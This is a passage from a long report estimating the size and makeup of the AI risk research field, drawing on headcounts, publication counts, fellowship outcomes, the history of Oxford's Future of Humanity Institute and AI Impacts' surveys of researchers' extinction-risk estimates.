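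The problem is probably worst for universities. A nonprofit that exists to study AI risk usually says so on its home page, while a professor with four students working on the subject has a page that looks like any other professor's. The Berkeley commenter also thought their own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. If all the university rows were too low by the same factor of 1.8, universities would have 227 technical FTEs and 32% of the total. One row is very little evidence about the other fourteen, but it shows how easily the share could change.

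The commenter also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical table has only one, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), China's research groups are concentrated at universities, and the consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in a single month, probably more than ten people could have written. If McAleese missed ten Chinese university groups the size of Yang's, adding them would also bring the universities' technical share to 32%.

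*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found a very different split among the 93 people it surveyed in AI safety and ethics: 71% were in academia, 19% at nonprofits, 7.5% in industry and 2% in government. Excluding students, who made up 29% of the sample, 59% were in academia. The 71% is not a reliable estimate of the share of the field in universities, because the survey was not a census, it included AI ethics, which has many more university staff than the narrower field McAleese had in mind, and it asked about research on human participants, which may interest academics more than engineers. Still, the survey is consistent with the suspicion that 16% is too low.

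Some of McAleese's estimates are too high. His non-technical table lists 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics. A researcher there wrote that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the figure to about 6. The researcher expected similar problems with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction for each organisation and may have set it too high.

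### How large the company teams are

Readers were also surprised by how few people McAleese found at the frontier companies. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese listed 30. McAleese said that he could be underestimating companies that had grown rapidly, and that they might also have many staff who work on safety only some of the time. His non-technical table includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic, an omission that one commenter found hard to justify.

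In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave a larger figure. The main AI companies had declined to say how many people they employed on safety, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times McAleese's figure.

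Glass.ai deliberately used a broad definition, which raised its count. It included people with vague titles like "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, who are usually outsiders paid for reporting faults. It also covered security and the prevention of harm to users' mental health, which McAleese would mostly have left out. But a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

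Anthropic's objection has some merit. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing both product work and safety work, and a job title doesn't show how their hours are divided. But the companies could settle the matter by publishing a number and defining what it counts. They again refused to give one, so the claim that "safety is everyone's job" can't be checked.

The number of AI risk researchers at Anthropic depends on how "AI risk" is defined. Anthropic says its Alignment team studies the risks of AI models and ways to keep future ones helpful and harmless. Its Interpretability team studies how language models work internally, and its Frontier Red Team examines what the models could do in cybersecurity and biosecurity and as autonomous systems. Most people would include these three teams in a count of AI risk researchers. Anthropic also has a Societal Impacts team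 that explores how people use AI and an Economic Research team that studies its effects on work and productivity. These two belong in the count if "AI risk" includes job losses and other social effects, as it does in *The AI Risk Repository*. McAleese put all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability.

The next table shows how the technical shares change if the company teams are larger than McAleese estimated and everything else stays the same. The last column replaces his figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's total of 373, which also includes xAI, and keeps his figure of 5 for Meta.

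| Employer | McAleese's figures | Company teams doubled | Company teams tripled | Glass.ai's company figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independents | 44% | 38% | 34% | 30% |
| Universities | 21% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Frontier companies | 15% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Start-ups | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Government | 8% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Technical FTEs | 604 | 694 | 784 | 892 |

If the company teams are twice as large, nonprofits still have well over the companies' number of FTEs. If they are three times as large, the two sectors are almost level, with 270 FTEs at the companies and 264 at nonprofits. With Glass.ai's figures, the companies are well ahead. The true answer probably lies in this range, which is too wide to say with confidence which sector employs the most technical researchers.

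If the company figures are corrected, the university figures should be too. Using Glass.ai's figures for companies and 1.8 times McAleese's figures for universities brings the technical total to about 990. Companies then have 38% of the total, nonprofits 27% and universities 23%, close to the universities' original 21%. Nonprofits seem to have had a large share of the original count partly because they are the easiest organisations to count. They are small, list their staff on their websites and call themselves AI safety organisations.

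Company teams also change faster than outsiders can follow. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team had about 20 people. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved it and both leaders had left. McAleese's figure for all of OpenAI's technical safety research in 2025 is 15 people, fewer than the Superalignment team had two years earlier. Either OpenAI's safety research had shrunk or McAleese missed much of it. OpenAI told Olson that it had large and growing teams working on safety.

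Other leaders also left. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left that November and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit by early October, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

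Departures like these get a lot of attention but are weak evidence about the size of the field. Schulman's move to Anthropic shifted a safety researcher from one company to another without changing the total. Weng went to a company that isn't in McAleese's table, so she would drop out of his count whatever she worked on there. When a company dissolves a team, some members may continue the same research under a different manager.

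### Nonprofits and start-ups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, is the oldest organisation in either table. Its founders first wanted to build advanced AI themselves, much as Good had urged in 1965, and only later focused on the danger. For most of its history MIRI worked on the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. In 2024 it gave up most of its technical research and turned to advocacy, so McAleese ends its technical row (10 FTEs) in that year and starts a non-technical row with 5.

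Most of the later nonprofits experiment on existing models instead. METR and Apollo Research test what models can do and how they behave, and Redwood Research works on "AI control", ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The median nonprofit in the technical table has only 5 FTEs, and the five largest (METR, Apart Research, MATS, Apollo and Constellation) have 118 of the sector's 264. Losing a single grant could therefore close many of these organisations, although their staff might well find work at another one.

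The non-technical nonprofits are larger on average. The biggest is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford and is now independent, with 40 FTEs. The group also includes think tanks, campaigners, forecasters and AI Lab Watch, a one-person website that monitored what companies did about safety.

The start-ups have to find customers or investors. Goodfire employs 29 of the start-ups' 73 FTEs, and several of the others, such as Lakera and Gray Swan, sell protection against attacks on AI systems. A company that stops people from tricking a bank's chatbot reduces a risk from AI, but its engineers may have no interest in loss of control. McAleese counted such companies under "AI security". If he had applied the same standard to large software firms, he would have had to add many more people.

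### Government institutes

Almost all the government staff in the count work at three bodies. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 and has 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. By McAleese's figures, it employs more technical AI risk researchers than any single company, although Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic is higher.

McAleese lists 50 FTEs at the EU AI Office, all in the non-technical table. The office helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, so many of its staff are better described as regulators than researchers. The figure is also suspiciously round, and it makes up more than half of the non-technical government total. If the right number were 25, government's share of the non-technical work would fall from 17% to 13%.

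The American body is much smaller in his table, with 10 FTEs. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June 2026. The bill would formally authorise the centre and give it $100 million a year, which would pay for a staff many times larger. Transformer also reported that House Democrats intended to oppose the bill and that Republican leaders were sceptical.

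Governments also have difficulty hiring because some of their AI risk jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most must be done in a particular capital city. A nonprofit can hire a good researcher from almost anywhere.

### Where graduates of training programmes go

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the largest, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, according to MATS (2026). In its advertisement for that programme, MATS said that it had trained 446 fellows in four years, that about 80% of its alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups.

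For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS. He found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. In reply to a reader, he estimated that around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

Clay treated these results as a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of "working in AI safety", so he used his own judgment in each case. His sample included only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have returned to ordinary software engineering may be less likely to mention it. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, which could make them look employed in the field when they were still trying to enter it. The agreement with MATS's own figure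 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a third of his profiles were from MATS.

MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 has similar problems. It had 123 respondents, probably about three in ten of those eligible, and MATS warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The published results are also inconsistent. In the summary, 50–80% or more of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but in the table of cohorts the figure is between 83% and 100%. The same table has at least half of every cohort at a frontier company, which would mean that many people had both kinds of employer at once. The table therefore isn't a reliable guide to where alumni work. The most likely explanation is a mistake in coding the answers.

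You can't tell what someone works on from their employer alone. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, published in 2024, reports that three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was helping start-ups that aimed to improve AI safety, which most people wouldn't call capabilities work. A count by employer would group the first two with Anthropic's Alignment team, while a count by job would have to divide the second between alignment and capabilities.

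These programmes have grown so quickly that McAleese's total may already be badly out of date. People who follow recruitment in the field expected research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people he found in the whole field in September 2025. Most of these graduates can't have found research jobs at the organisations on his list unless those organisations grew greatly. Employers report that they have plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they prefer to hire people who can work on their own.

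## AI risk research in universities

Universities employ AI risk researchers in research centres, which have their own directors and budgets, and in groups that individual professors run inside computer science departments. Some students have also set up their own groups. The September 2025 headcount lists 15 university entries among its technical organisations, with a total of 126 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two are centres, at Berkeley and Stanford, which together have 30 FTEs. The other 13 are individual professors' groups, with a median size of 8.

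### Research centres

The best-known centre was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 with enough money for three years. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), about 60% of its money up to 2016 came from the entrepreneur James Martin, through the Oxford school he had endowed. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided about 20% each. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute from 2006, and he warns that his history is not unbiased. In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they sometimes worked on subjects they thought less important because they could get funding for them.

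AI became one of the institute's main subjects only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI grew much longer than planned. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, more than three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had together given up to 2016. Just before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff.

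Sandberg writes that dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so the institute hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. The short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates. They also meant the university could later close the institute by letting contracts run out.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from the Oxford institute. The centre also works on engineered diseases, climate change and the loss of species, so it can apply to funders who have no interest in AI. Because of this broader focus, most of its staff aren't AI risk researchers, and it has only 3 FTEs in the 2025 headcount. The Leverhulme Centre for the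 Future of Intelligence, which it spun off in 2016, concentrates on AI.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. It is more like a collection of professors' research groups than the Oxford institute was. Its doctoral students take ordinary computer science degrees and publish at the usual AI conferences, so the university can understand their role much more easily.

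### How the Oxford institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although by its last years most of its researchers weren't philosophers. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose subject belonged to another faculty. The administration was also slow. Staff once counted 308 emails they had to read or write before they could spend a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved.

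In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and much of the £13.3 million went unspent. The following year the AI governance team, the institute's largest, left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By 2025 the centre was about as large as the institute had been at its peak. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

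In a statement, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university gave no reason in its own statement, which the Oxford Times printed. A spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, that "the decision was made" to close the institute, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue its work.

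For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the journalist Tom Ough sent the university detailed questions and got the same statement back. Bostrom told him that the official reason was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had meant to stifle their work. Several also blamed the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that described Bostrom as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also lists among the institute's failures that it didn't invest enough in university politics and that it kept an informal structure after it had grown too big for one.

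In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email can't have been the original cause, since the hiring freeze began more than two years earlier, but it may have made the closure harder to prevent.

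Most of the detail here comes from one side, because the faculty hasn't given its own account. Still, the institute had money that it couldn't spend, because a university centre can only hire through its university, so it seems clear that it didn't close for lack of funders. The faculty was also able to house an unconventional institute. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied big questions about the future, was still in the same faculty when Ough wrote, and he describes it as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand.

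### Professors' groups and student groups

A professor's research group depends on the professor, who wins the grants that pay for equipment, postdoctoral researchers and many of the doctoral students. The university usually pays the professor's salary. The department admits the students, but the professor chooses whom to supervise. A professor with a permanent post can study AI risk for decades without anyone's approval, as long as a funder pays for the students. But the group rarely outlives the professor's job. New York University's Alignment Research Group, under Sam Bowman, began in 2022 and had closed by the end of 2024.

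Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, founded in 2022, are even harder to sustain. They can't appoint staff or admit anyone to a degree, and their members do most of the work in their spare time. The founders graduate within a few years, so a group has to keep finding successors. Its main contribution is probably to interest people in the subject who later work on it elsewhere.

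### How to count publications

A bibliometric count, which is a count of publications by topic and author, can identify some of the researchers a headcount misses. An analyst chooses a database and search terms, decides which of the papers found are about the subject, and assigns each one to its authors' employers.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms like "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They collected Anthropic's publications from its website because OpenAlex had none, and also collected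 OpenAI's from its website.

To find the safety papers, the researchers kept those containing at least one of 23 words, such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "testing". That removed about half. They then used one of OpenAI's language models to check the remaining papers, and removed about two-thirds of them. The final set was 1,178 papers on what they call "safety and reliability", which includes making models more accurate and less biased as well as keeping them under control.

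The last step, assigning papers to employers, changes the totals a good deal. Suppose a paper has ten authors, six from Berkeley, three from Google and one from a nonprofit. Full counting credits each organisation with one paper, so the same paper is counted three times. Fractional counting gives Berkeley 0.6 of a paper, Google 0.3 and the nonprofit 0.1. Strauss and colleagues mainly used fractional counts. When an author listed several employers, they looked first for one of the eleven organisations in their study, so a professor in Toronto with a part-time job at Google would count entirely as a Google author.

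### Six universities and five companies

The table shows the results for the two groups. The percentages in the first two rows are shares of the two groups' combined total.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, full count | 795 (67%) | 383 (33%) |
| Safety papers, fractional count | 438 (63%) | 255 (37%) |
| All generative AI papers, fractional count | 3,578 | 1,527 |
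| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 12% | 17% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |

(Elsewhere Strauss and colleagues give lower totals for "all" generative AI papers, 3,140 and 1,272. The difference is exactly the number of safety papers, so those totals seem to leave them out.)

Together, the six universities published more safety papers than the companies, though these were a smaller share of their output. Google DeepMind, which in this dataset includes all of Google, published more safety papers than any single university. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety papers than any of the universities.

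A few highly cited papers can determine the result of a citation comparison. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, but the dataset contains only an earlier version with no citations. Including the cited version would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. People also cite a company's paper because they use the product it describes, which has little to do with how much the paper reduces risk.

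Strauss and colleagues included most of the important American companies but only six of the world's universities, so the 63% is not the universities' share of the whole field. Adding Oxford, Tsinghua and Toronto would have raised the university share.

The companies' safety papers are also mostly about different topics from the universities'. They focus on alignment and testing models, while research on ethics and bias comes mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues were especially worried about problems that appear once a product is in use. They searched for papers on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and similar subjects, which made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. They blame the companies' neglect on commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk. Those may well contribute, but the universities don't sell chatbots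 and their share is hardly any higher. Another of their explanations fits both groups better. Only the companies have the logs of how people use their products, so outsiders can't study much of that use, and the companies have reasons not to publish what they find.

### Counting the whole world's articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts AI safety articles from around the world. It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, under real conditions. The definition covers work on bias, explaining a model's decisions and coping with noisy data, but mostly leaves out public policy, research agendas and studies of privacy.

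There were too many articles to read, so staff labelled a sample by hand and wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to reproduce those labels. They kept the rules that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they marked as safety research. The team used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database.

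ETO warns that the classifier sometimes picks out the wrong articles, which matters more when the subject is rare. If 2,000 of 100,000 AI articles were about safety, a classifier that found 90% of them and wrongly picked out 1% of the others would return 1,800 correct articles and 980 wrong ones. More than a third of its "safety research" would be ordinary AI research, and would come from whichever institutions publish the most AI research overall.

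ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. A later edition, covering 2019 to 2024, counted 11,829 articles with an American author. This was 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. China had 6,772 (12%), Germany 2,588 and the UK 2,471. The Chinese figure excludes articles published only in Chinese.

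Comparing the American shares in the two editions shows nothing about America's real position, because either the classifier or the way ETO identified authors' countries must have changed. In the earlier edition, about 13,500 articles, or 30%, had an American author. The later edition has fewer, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, when the field was presumably much larger.

Universities and public institutes dominate the later edition. Carnegie Mellon comes top with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). The most productive company, apparently Google, had 363. The ten most productive companies had at most 1,787 in total, about 3% of all articles worldwide. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and power tools, is one of the ten, with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, although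 they have some of the best-known safety teams. Much of their work appears on their own websites, and many of ETO's articles lack information about the authors' employers, so 3% certainly understates companies' share of the research.

### What counts as a safety paper

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to show that AI safety covers much more than existential risk. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers, which brought in some work that had not been peer reviewed. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383.

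They sorted these papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group was noise and outliers, for example a classifier that makes mistakes when its training data contains wrong labels. The next largest was lack of monitoring, which includes research on how a model reaches its decisions. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers on whether a system would let people correct it and on what happens when an AI can change its own code. These are the questions that people who fear loss of control ask most often.

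Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search of journals is good evidence that many researchers work on safety without thinking about extinction. It is much weaker evidence of what proportion do, because the method overrepresents them. A search for "robust" will find a lot of work on noisy data. Researchers who worry about loss of control often publish on company websites or forums, which a journal search misses. One of these forums, LessWrong, grew out of a blog that the Oxford institute helped to start. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a complete analysis would have to include the forums.

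The same problem affects studies of who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that people who write safety papers rarely co-author with people who write ethics papers. They selected papers by keyword, then used a Google language model to classify each one's main contribution as safety or ethics.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) compares Roytburg and Miller's sorting with another one, using 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. In the second sorting, 81% of their ethics papers got the same label, but only 27% of their 1,882 safety papers did. Another 31% of the safety papers went into a class for reliability, which covers topics such as robustness and uncertainty, and 32% went into general machine learning. Some of these papers used safety vocabulary in a different sense.

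This set contains about 510 safety papers, or about 1,100 if reliability counts as safety. Including reliability also makes the gap between safety and ethics harder to interpret. If nearly two-thirds of the "safety" papers are about reliability or general machine learning, many of the safety researchers are ordinary engineers, and there is no special reason to expect them to write papers with ethicists. The researchers who worry about extinction might be further from the ethicists than Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest, or closer, and finding out would require separating them from the engineers.

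### Why publications favour universities

According to the headcount, universities have 58% of the technical FTEs at universities and frontier companies combined, or 25% if Glass.ai's much larger figures are used for the companies. In Strauss and colleagues' fractional count, six universities alone account for 63% of the papers, and in ETO's data companies account for a tiny share.

Some of the difference comes from people left out of the headcount. Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Georgia Tech and the Technical University of Munich are among ETO's ten most productive organisations, with 1,780 articles between them, but none of the four appears in the headcount. Even if only a small fraction of those articles are about the risks of advanced AI, some researchers there probably study those risks.

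But counting papers also exaggerates universities' share of the research. Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, while a company researcher can spend a year testing an unreleased model and publish nothing. Google DeepMind's generative AI publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reports that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. They think its shift from pure research towards its Gemini product probably also contributed. Either could reduce publications even if the safety team didn't shrink.

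ETO counts articles, so a doctoral student who writes one paper on noisy data and then spends three years on speech recognition adds to its total, but would add very little to a count of full-time AI risk researchers. ETO's count also understates the work of nonprofits, because they often publish reports on their own websites and the policy groups among them write about subjects that ETO mostly excludes.

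The headcount figure of 21% probably understates the universities' share of technical AI risk research, and the shares based on publications overstate it. The publication data can't show where between them the true share lies, because nobody has counted the papers that the companies didn't publish.

### From universities to companies

Strauss and colleagues write that academic experts "constantly move to corporate AI research labs and back to academia". They say hiring decisions show this but give no figures. They also found surprisingly few papers with authors from both academia and corporate labs, so researchers may move between the two more readily than they collaborate across them.

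AI companies attract researchers because they have the newest models before anyone else, records of how millions of people use them and reports of what has gone wrong. They can also pay more than universities, where even a rich institute has to follow pay rules. Ough notes that new hires at the Oxford institute had to fit into the university's pay structure however much its donors gave.

Former members of that institute have taken different routes. Jan Leike became head of alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI, and Owain Evans now leads a small research organisation, Truthful AI. Toby Ord stayed in Oxford, at the Martin School. These examples can't show how often academics leave secure jobs for companies, because these people are prominent and some of them had to leave when the institute was closing.

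Publication records could answer that question. Papers usually list their authors' employers, so a researcher could take everyone who wrote a safety paper at a university in, say, 2020 and check the employers listed on their next few papers. The main difficulty is that people who join a company and stop publishing would look the same in the data as people who left research.

A professor's departure has a larger effect than most departures because the professor's students need a new supervisor and the grants may have to end or move. The median group has 8 FTEs, so one professor's resignation could reduce the universities' total by 8 FTEs, even if nobody else in the group joins a company.

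## What AI researchers and forecasters say about the risk

Few people who publish AI papers study AI's risks, but several teams have surveyed them about those risks. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Each time, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3% said existential risk. These results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions, although that may not explain the whole gap.

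### The AI Impacts questions

In the first survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, respondents estimated the chance of five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer was 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for one that was good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These figures add up to 80% because they are medians of separate answers, which need not total 100%. Respondents also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, an idea I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Half thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely.

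"Extremely bad" can mean many things, and extinction was only an example. In 2022 AI Impacts added more specific questions, and by 2023 there were three versions. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, gives their wording:

- The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
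- The control version asks about the same outcome, but with human "inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.
- The 100-year version is the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

Each respondent got one version at random. In 2023 the median was 5% for the general version (mean about 16%), 10% for the control version (mean about 19%) and 5% for the 100-year version (mean about 14%). Everyone also got the 2016 question about extremely bad outcomes, and the median was again 5%. About a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version, because the others received a different version, and 95% answered one of the three.

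All of these questions cover more than extinction. They include permanent disempowerment, in which people might all survive but lose any say over their future. The wording is therefore closer to Bostrom's concept of existential risk than to extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that it may be a small part, because some respondents described other outcomes in their comments. It is therefore a mistake to report that the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction.

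### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) and UCL's survey from the summer of 2024 had 4,260, so AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* can't be right to call the fourth survey the largest of AI researchers conducted at the time.

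The table compares the four rounds. Its last column gives the year by which respondents thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing. Those years and the 2024 results come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Median answer to the general question | Machine intelligence 50% likely by |
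|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The survey rounds are fairly comparable. Almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The main change is that the survey expanded from authors at two conferences in the first two rounds to authors from five conferences and a journal in the later ones.

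Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18.3%. The median can jump because people tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 answers in 2024 (about 759) were 10% or higher. If about 15 of those had been 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried during the year, but "doubled" makes the change sound much larger than it was.

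Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same policy as a 17% chance, which is to try to make it far smaller. That argument works less well for someone who trusts neither number than for someone who believes one of them.

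The fourth survey's data was more than 18 months old when the survey appeared. In a newer survey on policy, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Their answers don't show how high they think the risk is, since a person might want to slow down because of a 2% risk, or because of job losses.

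### How much the wording matters

Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI advances could lead to a catastrophe, so the outcome in the control version can't be more probable than the one in the general version. But in 2023 the median answer to the control version was twice as high. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two random groups gave answers that can't both be right. The control version may make the catastrophe easier to imagine because it mentions a specific way for things to go wrong.

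The surveys contain a larger inconsistency about dates. In 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every *occupation* would be automated by 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates shouldn't be 56 years apart. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio.

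The format of the answer can matter even more. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gave some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to write the probability of extinction as "1 in X". These respondents gave probabilities almost a million times lower than those given in the ordinary format. A reduction of that size would turn a 5% chance into about 1 in 20 million.

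AI Impacts doubts that people who answer 5% mean a tiny number. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and an answer of 50% is unlikely to be a confused way of saying "almost never". Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of respondents who hadn't. Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, Karger's result has appeared only once. These are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 20 million. But if examples about lightning can change the answers that much, many people don't have a settled probability in mind before they are asked.

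Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds, usually seeing the group's answers in between. These experts judged that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a large cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts, which seem far less alarming. With practical safeguards in place, the number of risks above 10% fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality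 and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

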